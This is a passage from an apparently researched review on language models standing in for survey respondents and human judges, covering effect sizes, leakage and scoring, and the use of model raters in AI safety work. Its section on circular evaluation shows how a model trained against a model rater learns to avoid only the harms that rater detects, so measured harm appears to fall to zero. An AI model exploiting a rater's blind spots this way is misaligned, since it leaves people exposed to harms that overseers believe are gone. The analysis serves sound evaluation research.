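so simulated effects with exactly the right spread and a correlation of 0.6 also produce a slope of 0.6. In that case the sizes are right overall, but the simulation gives some of the large effects to the wrong messages. Shrinking the forecasts is still the best way to reduce the average error, but it doesn't improve the ranking.

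The same formula casts doubt on one of Verasight's findings. Morris and Leff concluded that GPT-5.2 pulls its estimates towards the middle because regressing the simulated share for each answer option on the real share gave a slope of 0.82. But that slope equals the correlation times the spread of the simulated shares, divided by the spread of the real ones. Unless the correlation were perfect, the slope would be below 1 even if the two spreads were equal. With an average error of 14.5 points, the correlation was far from perfect, so the simulated shares may well have been as extreme as the real ones. Pew's finding that some answers looked nearly universal fits this explanation better than it fits estimates pulled towards the middle.

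### How often simulated effects are too large

Hou and Wang reanalysed two public collections that pair human and simulated results for the same experiments. One contains replicated scenario studies, in which participants read about a situation and respond to it, and the other contains text-based survey experiments. Ignoring the sign, GPT-4's estimate of an effect was larger than the human estimate in 68.4 percent of cases for the scenario studies and 52.9 percent for the survey experiments.

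If neither source exaggerated, the figure should be close to 50 percent. The second result is near that level, while the first shows a clear tendency toward larger simulated effects. But these percentages don't measure how much larger the simulated effects are. The figure would be 68 percent whether the simulated effects in those cases were slightly larger or several times larger. Simulated effects could also exceed the human ones only half the time and still be too large on average, if the excesses are big and the shortfalls small. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the two percentages may not describe newer models.

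Variance compression can exaggerate effects even when the averages are correct. Psychologists often report an effect in standard deviations, meaning they divide the difference between the groups' averages by the spread of the answers. Suppose a message raises the average answer by 0.2 points on a scale. If the standard deviation among real people is 1.0, the effect is 0.2. If the simulated answers have the same difference but a standard deviation of only 0.6, the effect becomes 0.33. Researchers who compare standardised effects should also check the raw differences.

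If a simulation exaggerates an effect, a team that uses it to plan an experiment will recruit too few people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* (in standard deviations) at the usual significance level, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people per group. If the simulation predicts 0.4, the team recruits 100 per group. If the real effect is 0.2, the experiment needed 400 per group, and with 100 it has only about a 29 percent chance of detecting the effect. It will probably miss the effect, and the team may conclude that an effective message doesn't work. Hou and Wang note more generally that choosing which interventions to try requires only the right direction and order of effects, while planning a sample requires the right effect sizes.

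### Who responds to the treatment

Many experiments test whether a treatment works better for some people, or in some situations, than others. This difference between two treatment effects is called an interaction. Hou and Wang cite Cui and colleagues (2025) as showing why researchers need to check main effects and interactions separately.

A forecast can easily get the main effect right and the interaction wrong. Suppose a message raises support by 6 points among Democrats and 2 points among Republicans, and the two groups are equally large. The main effect and the interaction are then both 4 points.

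| | Democrats | Republicans | Main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | +6 | +2 | +4 | 4 |
| Simulation that ignores party | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Simulation that exaggerates party | +10 | −2 | +4 | 12 |

All three rows have the same main effect. The last simulation would also lead a campaign to keep the message away from Republicans, even though the message works on them. Most subgroup evidence suggests that this is the more likely error with political questions.

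The human estimates of interactions are also less precise than those of main effects. With equal groups, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the main effect, because an interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half the sample and each with its own error. Even a perfect simulation would therefore match the human interactions less closely than the human main effects. A fair test compares the mismatch between simulation and humans with the mismatch between two halves of the human sample, as the Baltimore team did for its rankings.

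Predicting how each individual will respond is harder still. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports the 19 preregistered studies of digital twins described earlier, which covered 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model given no personal information, and their distortions included stereotyping and too little variation between twins. Interviews did improve survey predictions in the study of 1,052 Americans, but Hou and Wang note that the gains were weaker for economic choices with real money at stake.

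### When the model has already read the answer

A model that reproduces a survey result may have inferred it from what it learned about people, or it may have memorised the published result. Researchers call the second case leakage, and a test on old data cannot distinguish the two. Verasight's Senate report argues that a language model trained on news and encyclopedias deserves little credit for reproducing past election results.

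Leakage makes a test invalid, but it doesn't necessarily make a forecast bad. Past approval ratings help forecast next month's, so it is reasonable to use a model that has learned them, though looking up last month's rating is a simpler alternative. A team makes a mistake when it sees a small error on a famous question and expects an equally small error on a question that nobody has asked.

The persona can also contain the answer. Hou and Wang point out that if an interview with a participant already covers the topic of the test question, predicting the answer amounts to looking it up. They recommend testing on people, topics and survey years that neither the model nor the prompt has used, chosen to match how the team will use the simulation. A team filling gaps in an existing panel can use the members' old answers, but a team forecasting the views of strangers cannot.

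Researchers have used several designs to keep the answers out of reach:

- They simulate experiments whose results nobody has published yet, which was part of the work by Ashokkumar and colleagues.
- They use human answers collected after the model's training ended, as Bang and colleagues did with polls from autumn 2026.
- They publish the model's predictions before the human data exist.

The first two designs depend on knowing what the training text contained and when it ended, and on the provider not having updated the model since. An unpublished study may also have appeared in a talk or a preregistration. The third design is the strongest because the results don't exist when the team commits to its forecasts. It also prevents the team from trying many settings and reporting the best one.

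*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions*, the Baltimore study, is the clearest example of the third design. The team fixed its hypotheses, tests and thresholds for success in advance, as well as its predictions, and four of its six main hypotheses passed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median error in predicting a question's average answer was 0.06, and 14 of the 22 predicted averages were within 0.10 of the actual ones. These are decent results for questions whose answers GPT-4.1 can't have seen.

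Some of the wrong predictions concern everyday local behavior. GPT-4.1 predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than White residents, by 0.41 standard deviations. In the survey, Black residents kept them open longer, by 0.11 standard deviations. The model also predicted almost no difference between the city and the county, but city residents kept their windows open noticeably longer. The team suggests that access to air conditioning may play a part. National text probably contains little about who has air conditioning in Baltimore.

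The preregistered result is less settled for the GPT-4.1 versions the team trained on earlier waves of the survey. Training on the 2024 wave raised the correlation for the gap between conservatives and liberals from 0.08 to 0.54, but training on the 2025 wave raised it only to 0.11. With 22 questions, a difference that large could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring a model by how many individual answers it predicts correctly can favor a model that gets the group's distribution of answers wrong. Suppose 60 percent of a group would answer yes. A model that always answers yes is right about 60 percent of the individuals, while one that answers yes at random 60 percent of the time is right about only 52 percent of them on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The first model scores higher even though it portrays the group as unanimous.

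Hou and Wang recommend a rule that rewards the honest percentage. For a question with several options, the expected penalty is

penalty = Σ (*v* − *p*)² + 1 − Σ *p*²

where *v* is the forecast probability of an option and *p* is the real share of people who choose it. Only the first sum depends on the forecast, and it is zero when the forecast equals the real shares. In the example, the penalty is 0.48 for a forecast of 60 percent and 0.80 for a forecast of 100 percent. They add that any baseline should have the same information as the model. A regression that includes party is too strict a comparison for a model that had only age and sex, and one without party is too lenient for a model that had all three.

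This rule applies to one question at a time. A forecast can get every question right and still combine the answers in ways that real people don't, so accuracy on each question is enough for a headline figure but not for analyzing how opinions are related.

### Whether newer models forecast better

Verasight's reports cover five OpenAI models over about a year and a half and show no steady improvement. GPT-4o mini missed Trump's approval by about 4 points in 2025. When the team moved to GPT-5 and added voting records and each person's view of Trump's tariffs, the congressional vote forecast improved, the approval forecast got worse, and the immigration forecast stayed far off. GPT-5.2 had the 12.1-point error on political questions in January 2026, and GPT-5.4 came within 2.1 points on approval in June. GPT-6-sol did worse than the polling averages in November.

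These figures can't be read as a trend, because the questions, the personas and the method of obtaining answers changed nearly every time. The better comparison is within the June report, where neither switching to newer models nor combining several models reduced the error. The improvement on approval seems to have come largely from the human interviews and from having the model reason about each profile.

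Bang and colleagues did find large differences between models that answered the same questions. Most of those models estimated national percentages directly, whereas Verasight has its models answer for one persona at a time. Since models generally describe a population better than they simulate its members, the gains from a more capable model may disappear when it simulates individuals. If so, a team that needs only an overall percentage would do better to ask the model for it directly.

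## When a model stands in for human judges in AI safety research

An election forecast can eventually be checked against the result. In AI safety research, a model is often used to avoid asking people, so nobody ever collects the answers that could be used to check it. The model may simulate a respondent with a persona, or it may rate text under written instructions without one. In both cases, the researchers want to know how people would judge something, so the errors of a simulated survey apply.

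### Where models replace people

| Job | Target population | Error most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rating whether an output is harmful | Everyone who may see the output | Response error: a minority's objections disappear |
| Supplying preferences for training | Future users of the trained model | Response error: one model's leanings replace many people's |
| Playing the user in tests of an assistant | Everyone who will use the assistant, including confused and hostile people | Coverage: the simulation lacks unusual users |
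| Standing for the public when developers draft rules for models | Everyone the rules affect | Response error: opinions fit together too well |
| Judging research | Experienced researchers in the field | Validity: expert preference may not measure quality |

Errors in training preferences spread furthest. Developers train a model towards the answers that judges prefer in pairwise comparisons, so the judges' leanings can affect every later answer. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite work by Rozado in which most conversational models gave left-leaning answers to political tests, while their base versions were comparatively neutral. A post-trained model that supplies preferences would probably pass such a lean on to the next model.

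When a model simulates users, the main risk is that it simulates only ordinary ones. Suppose an assistant fails 2 percent of ordinary users and 30 percent of confused ones, and 5 percent of users are confused. The real failure rate is 3.4 percent (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30), but a test with only ordinary simulated users would put it at 2 percent, no matter how many conversations the team ran. The models that Kumagae and Kaneko tested on opinion surveys similarly missed less typical respondents.

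Some tests also need a simulated person who thinks strategically, such as a fraudster trying to outwit an assistant. Gao and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) tested this ability with a game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects a request for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so a request shows how many steps ahead the player is thinking. Nearly all the models and prompting methods failed to reproduce the spread of human requests. The causes varied unpredictably and included the prompt's language, the assigned role and the models' safeguards.

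Developers who consult simulated citizens about rules for AI face the problems described earlier for attitude surveys. All four models in the Eurobarometer test, for example, were too negative about AI at work. Pew's objection that a forecast gives the public no voice is also stronger here, because the public would have to live with the rules.

### One harm rating, from the question to the verdict

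Research on who finds what harmful usually starts with DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023. Its raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. One version has 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. The other has 990 conversations, with raters from the United States and India.

*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for simulated behaviour, reproduces one of the 990 conversations, in which a person says that they are fine and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to say whether they perceived this last reply as unsafe for any reason, and could answer yes, no or unsure. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its users would answer yes, and asks a model to answer the question as each of 1,000 personas.

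The validity of the question is doubtful even with human raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) analysed the DICES ratings and found that raters had misread the task and labelled the whole conversation instead of the last reply. A model that followed the instruction would disagree with them partly because it did the task properly. Its developer would have to decide whether the model should predict what users think of a reply or what labels raters gave.

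Coverage is a problem for both the personas and the human benchmark. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the raters in eight datasets of human ratings. Of the 119 raters it counts for the larger DICES version, 45 percent were Asian and 23 percent White. In PRISM, a collection of feedback on AI conversations from 1,303 people, 68.5 percent were White and 0.9 percent Middle Eastern. A developer with users in Egypt could write Egyptian personas, but neither dataset would help much in checking the personas' answers.

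Sampling error applies to the outputs being rated as well as to the raters. Researchers often choose difficult outputs on purpose, so the level of disagreement in their data doesn't carry over to everyday outputs. Nonresponse is also unlikely to be random. People may skip texts that upset them, and a model's safeguards may block answers about the worst material, so either human or model ratings can be missing where they matter most.

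Response error is probably the most serious error. Suppose 60 percent of a minority that makes up 8 percent of users find the reply unsafe, and so do 10 percent of everyone else. The true share is 14 percent (0.08 × 60 + 0.92 × 10). If the model always gives each group's most common answer, every simulated member of the minority objects and nobody else does, so the simulated share is 8 percent. The usual margin of error would be only about ±1.7 points. The simulation also misidentifies the objectors, because about two-thirds of the real ones are outside the minority.

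In the processing step, the developer turns the answers into a verdict. If the rule is to withdraw any reply that one user in ten finds unsafe, the developer would withdraw this reply based on the real public's answers but keep it based on the simulated public's. Under a majority vote, the developer would keep it in both cases. Weighting the personas could correct the minority's share of the sample, but not the wrong answers.

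### How simulated ratings compare with those of different groups

The largest follow-up to DICES moved from chat to images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) present DIVE, a set of 1,000 prompts and the images that models generated from them. They formed 30 groups by combining two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each through Prolific, an online panel. The main analysis covers 637 people. Each rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, both for how harmful they found the image and for how harmful they thought others would find it.

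The groups differed only slightly. The probability that a randomly chosen woman's rating was higher than a randomly chosen man's was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. The corresponding figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest age bands. People differ far more as individuals than by group, as they do in attitude surveys. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an analysis by Hu and Collier in which traits such as gender, age and education explained less than 10 percent of the variance in most subjective labelling tasks.

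Small average differences can still change verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated the common practice of averaging five ratings to label an image safe or unsafe. Groups of South Asian, Latino and Black raters would each have flagged 24 to 28 images for bias that the other raters would have passed, or 5 to 6 percent of the 450 images in that category. The share would be smaller among ordinary images, because the team favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

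The researchers then gave the rating task to a small version of Gemma, Google's open model. Without a persona, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.024 with those of the human groups. Adding the group's gender, age and ethnicity to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.23, and adding examples of human ratings did not raise it further.

The correlation rose to nearly the same level for every group, between 0.22 and 0.25, so perhaps any mention of a person changed how the model approached the task. Naming the wrong group would test this, and when Cao and colleagues named random countries after fine-tuning, most of the gain remained. A rank correlation of 0.23 is low, but agreement among the human raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which limits how high the correlation could be. Rastogi and colleagues also point out that the model was small by current standards.

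The evidence on adding traits to a persona is mixed. In the human data, raters who shared both age and ethnicity sometimes agreed with one another much more than raters who shared only age. This was clearest among young Black raters, and it is a reason to use detailed personas. But *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), which covers five labelling tasks including toxicity and offensiveness, reports that more attributes can lower a model's agreement with people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares a model's ratings of social media posts with the whole spread of ratings from people in the matching group and, as its subtitle indicates, finds that persona prompts help with some groups and hurt with others. A developer therefore can't assume that a persona improves the ratings for the group it names.

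### Judging research in place of experts

Leading AI companies want models to do part of the research on AI safety. A model that proposes hundreds of projects is useful only if someone can tell which are worth doing, and experienced researchers have little time. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could make that choice as researchers do. They built the test in four steps:

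1. They took 93 project proposals by researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, work out what questions might have led to them. After adding questions of their own and filtering, they had 45.
2. They had the same model write three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.
3. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
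4. They kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least 2 points apart. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs.

The team estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77 percent of the time, based on scores that could come from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. The models' agreement ranged from about 41 to 60 percent, with Claude Fable 5 the highest.

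The 60 percent is weak evidence of any skill. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically land within about 5 points of 50 percent. If all 19 models in the main comparison guessed independently, the best would be expected to reach about 60 percent by luck. There is some evidence of skill, because Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when allowed to reason for longer, and improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. But none of the other four models in that comparison improved in both formats.

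Baig and colleagues found two errors that survey methodologists would recognise. The first is an order effect, in which swapping the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The second is a misreading of the task. The instructions told the judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs from different questions. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, much worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 points.

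The human benchmark also has weaknesses. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Of the disagreements they discussed, 17 percent came from misreading the proposal, 23 percent from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 percent from different views of what makes a project valuable. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but the last two are real differences of opinion, and the benchmark leaves out most of them because it keeps only confident judgements with large gaps.

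The researchers had 90 minutes to review fifteen proposals before the discussion, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. All ten researchers came from two organisations, so a high score would show that a model shares those researchers' preferences, but not that the projects it picks would succeed.

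Later events can supply a different benchmark. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what four research communities published in 2026. The models proposed the same tasks and methods as the communities but rarely the same concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts rated the models' proposals below the real papers, with the clearest gap in expected success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Comparing proposals with later publications avoids relying on quick opinions, but it assumes that whatever a field published was the right answer.

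The wording of the instructions can matter more than the model's ability to judge. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had models sort research proposals into sound and weak, and compared the results with experts' labels. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught 5.4 percent of the weak proposals and passed every sound one. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6 percent of the weak proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A team that reported only one of these results would describe the model either as approving nearly everything or as a fairly strict reviewer.

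Experts are also hard to recruit for surveys. Staff at security operations centres, who watch an organisation's networks for attacks, are especially hard to recruit because of heavy workloads, burnout and confidentiality rules. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six of these professionals about their use of AI and had six models simulate the same six people. They ran each model ten times with default settings. They also tried to reproduce the published totals of larger surveys, including surveys from several years.

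The models' answers were consistent but systematically different from the experts'. They varied less, stayed closer to the middle of the scale and made the experts seem more alike. Part of this may come from the framework, which combines the ten runs by taking the most common answer or the median and so removes variation that one run would show. Six people are also too few to measure how much experts disagree. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend simulated experts for trying out a questionnaire and generating hypotheses, but not as replacements for real experts.

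### When the judge and the judged share their training

Surveying a product's users doesn't usually change them, but AI developers often use a model's ratings to train the next model, then have the same kind of model rate the result. This makes the evaluation circular, because the new model has learned to avoid the faults that the rater can detect.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 answers, and people would find 100 of them harmful. A model rater flags 60 of these and misses 40. The developer trains the model until it stops giving the kind of answer the rater flags. The rater now finds no harmful answers, while people would still find 40. Harmful answers appear to have fallen by 100 percent but have really fallen by 60 percent. A check against human ratings before the training would have shown that the rater caught 60 percent of the harmful answers. The developer can't rely on that check after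 the training, because the rater catches none of the 40 that remain.

Using a different company's model as the rater helps less than one might expect. As reported earlier, GPT and Claude models of similar strength made strongly correlated errors on survey questions. Rastogi and colleagues found a comparable case in the DIVE safety ratings. They compared raters trained in a safety policy with two automatic safety classifiers, and all three passed 307 of the 450 images in the bias category. All three missed many cases of bias that the 637 people identified. Without the wider human data, a researcher would have found their agreement reassuring.

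In some evaluations, models do nearly every step. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, set out to measure how views of safety differ between groups. A Mistral model sorted prompts from DICES into 14 kinds of harm, and a Llama model wrote more prompts for the rare kinds. Three other models then rated how safe each prompt was, with a demographic description attached. No person checked the sorting, the new prompts or the ratings. The team chose this partly to eliminate the subjectivity of human raters, which is what the study was meant to measure.

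The three models' ratings were highly reliable, at up to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they changed little with the demographic description. Naseem and colleagues present this as evidence that safety evaluation can be demographically robust. The result fits at least as well with models that ignore the persona, and only a comparison with human ratings could show which explanation is right. The benchmark's 43,050 prompts also exactly match the number of human ratings in the smaller DICES version (350 conversations × 123 raters), so it may count the same conversation many times. The team used different models to build the benchmark and to rate it, but each set included one from Meta's Llama family.

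Circularity can also make models look worse than they are. In TASTE, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and graded many drafts, and only the better ones went to the researchers. This removed many of the weaknesses that such a model can detect, so the remaining differences may be unusually hard for models to judge, especially Claude models. The models that scored poorly might do better on proposals that people wrote and nobody had filtered.

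Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring what a method does instead of asking a judge about it. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. They then tried the best methods on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not worked with. The baseline came from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. This approach works only for failures that someone already knows how to measure, and it is still partly circular if another model grades the benchmark.

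### What simulation spares people, and when a small human check is enough

The best argument for using models as raters in safety work is that they spare people from viewing violent, sexual and hateful material. Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to view or skip it, pointed raters to mental health resources and encouraged breaks, but precautions like these can only reduce distress.

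Human raters are an imperfect standard too. They misread instructions, get tired and disagree, as the ratings in DICES and TASTE show. If only one person rates each output, the verdict depends heavily on who that person is. A model at least applies the same reading of the instructions every time, and the developer can correct that reading once someone notices a mistake.

Cost is a weaker argument for using model raters. Rastogi and colleagues paid each person $22.50, so the 637 raters in the main analysis cost about $14,300 before recruitment fees. For that sum, which is small for a company training a leading model, they got ratings from 30 groups on 1,000 images. Model raters are hardest to replace for rating every output of a model in daily use, because collecting such ratings from people would be impossible.

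A sensible approach is to have the model rate every output and people check a random sample. Suppose a model rates 10,000 outputs and passes 9,600. People then rate 300 of the passed outputs, chosen at random, and find three harmful. The best estimate is that 1 percent of the passed outputs, or 96, are harmful, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 280. This check is enough for a developer who can accept 500 missed outputs, but one whose limit is 50 needs a larger sample or a better rater.

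With five people rating each output, this check takes 1,500 ratings. At the pace of the DIVE raters, the work would take 30 people and cost less than $700, and they would see only 3 percent of the material. Researchers can also use the same ratings to adjust the model's estimate of the overall harm rate by residual correction.

A small human check is also enough for comparing two versions of an assistant if the rater makes similar errors on both, because people then only need to confirm that the errors are similar. The errors often differ if the developer trained one version on the rater's judgements, as in the example with 1,000 answers, so that comparison needs a fresh human sample after the training.

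Other questions need much more human data. Thirty people can't show whether 30 groups differ, so a claim about each group needs raters from each group. Checking a model that judges research also takes a lot of human data, because experts agree on only some of the cases. Distinguishing a model that is right 60 percent of the time from one that guesses takes about 200 pairs, more than twice as many as TASTE has. A team that used human ratings to improve its prompt or choose its model needs new ratings to check the result. Hou and Wang advise counting the human answers used for each purpose separately, so that readers can see how many people the simulation needed.
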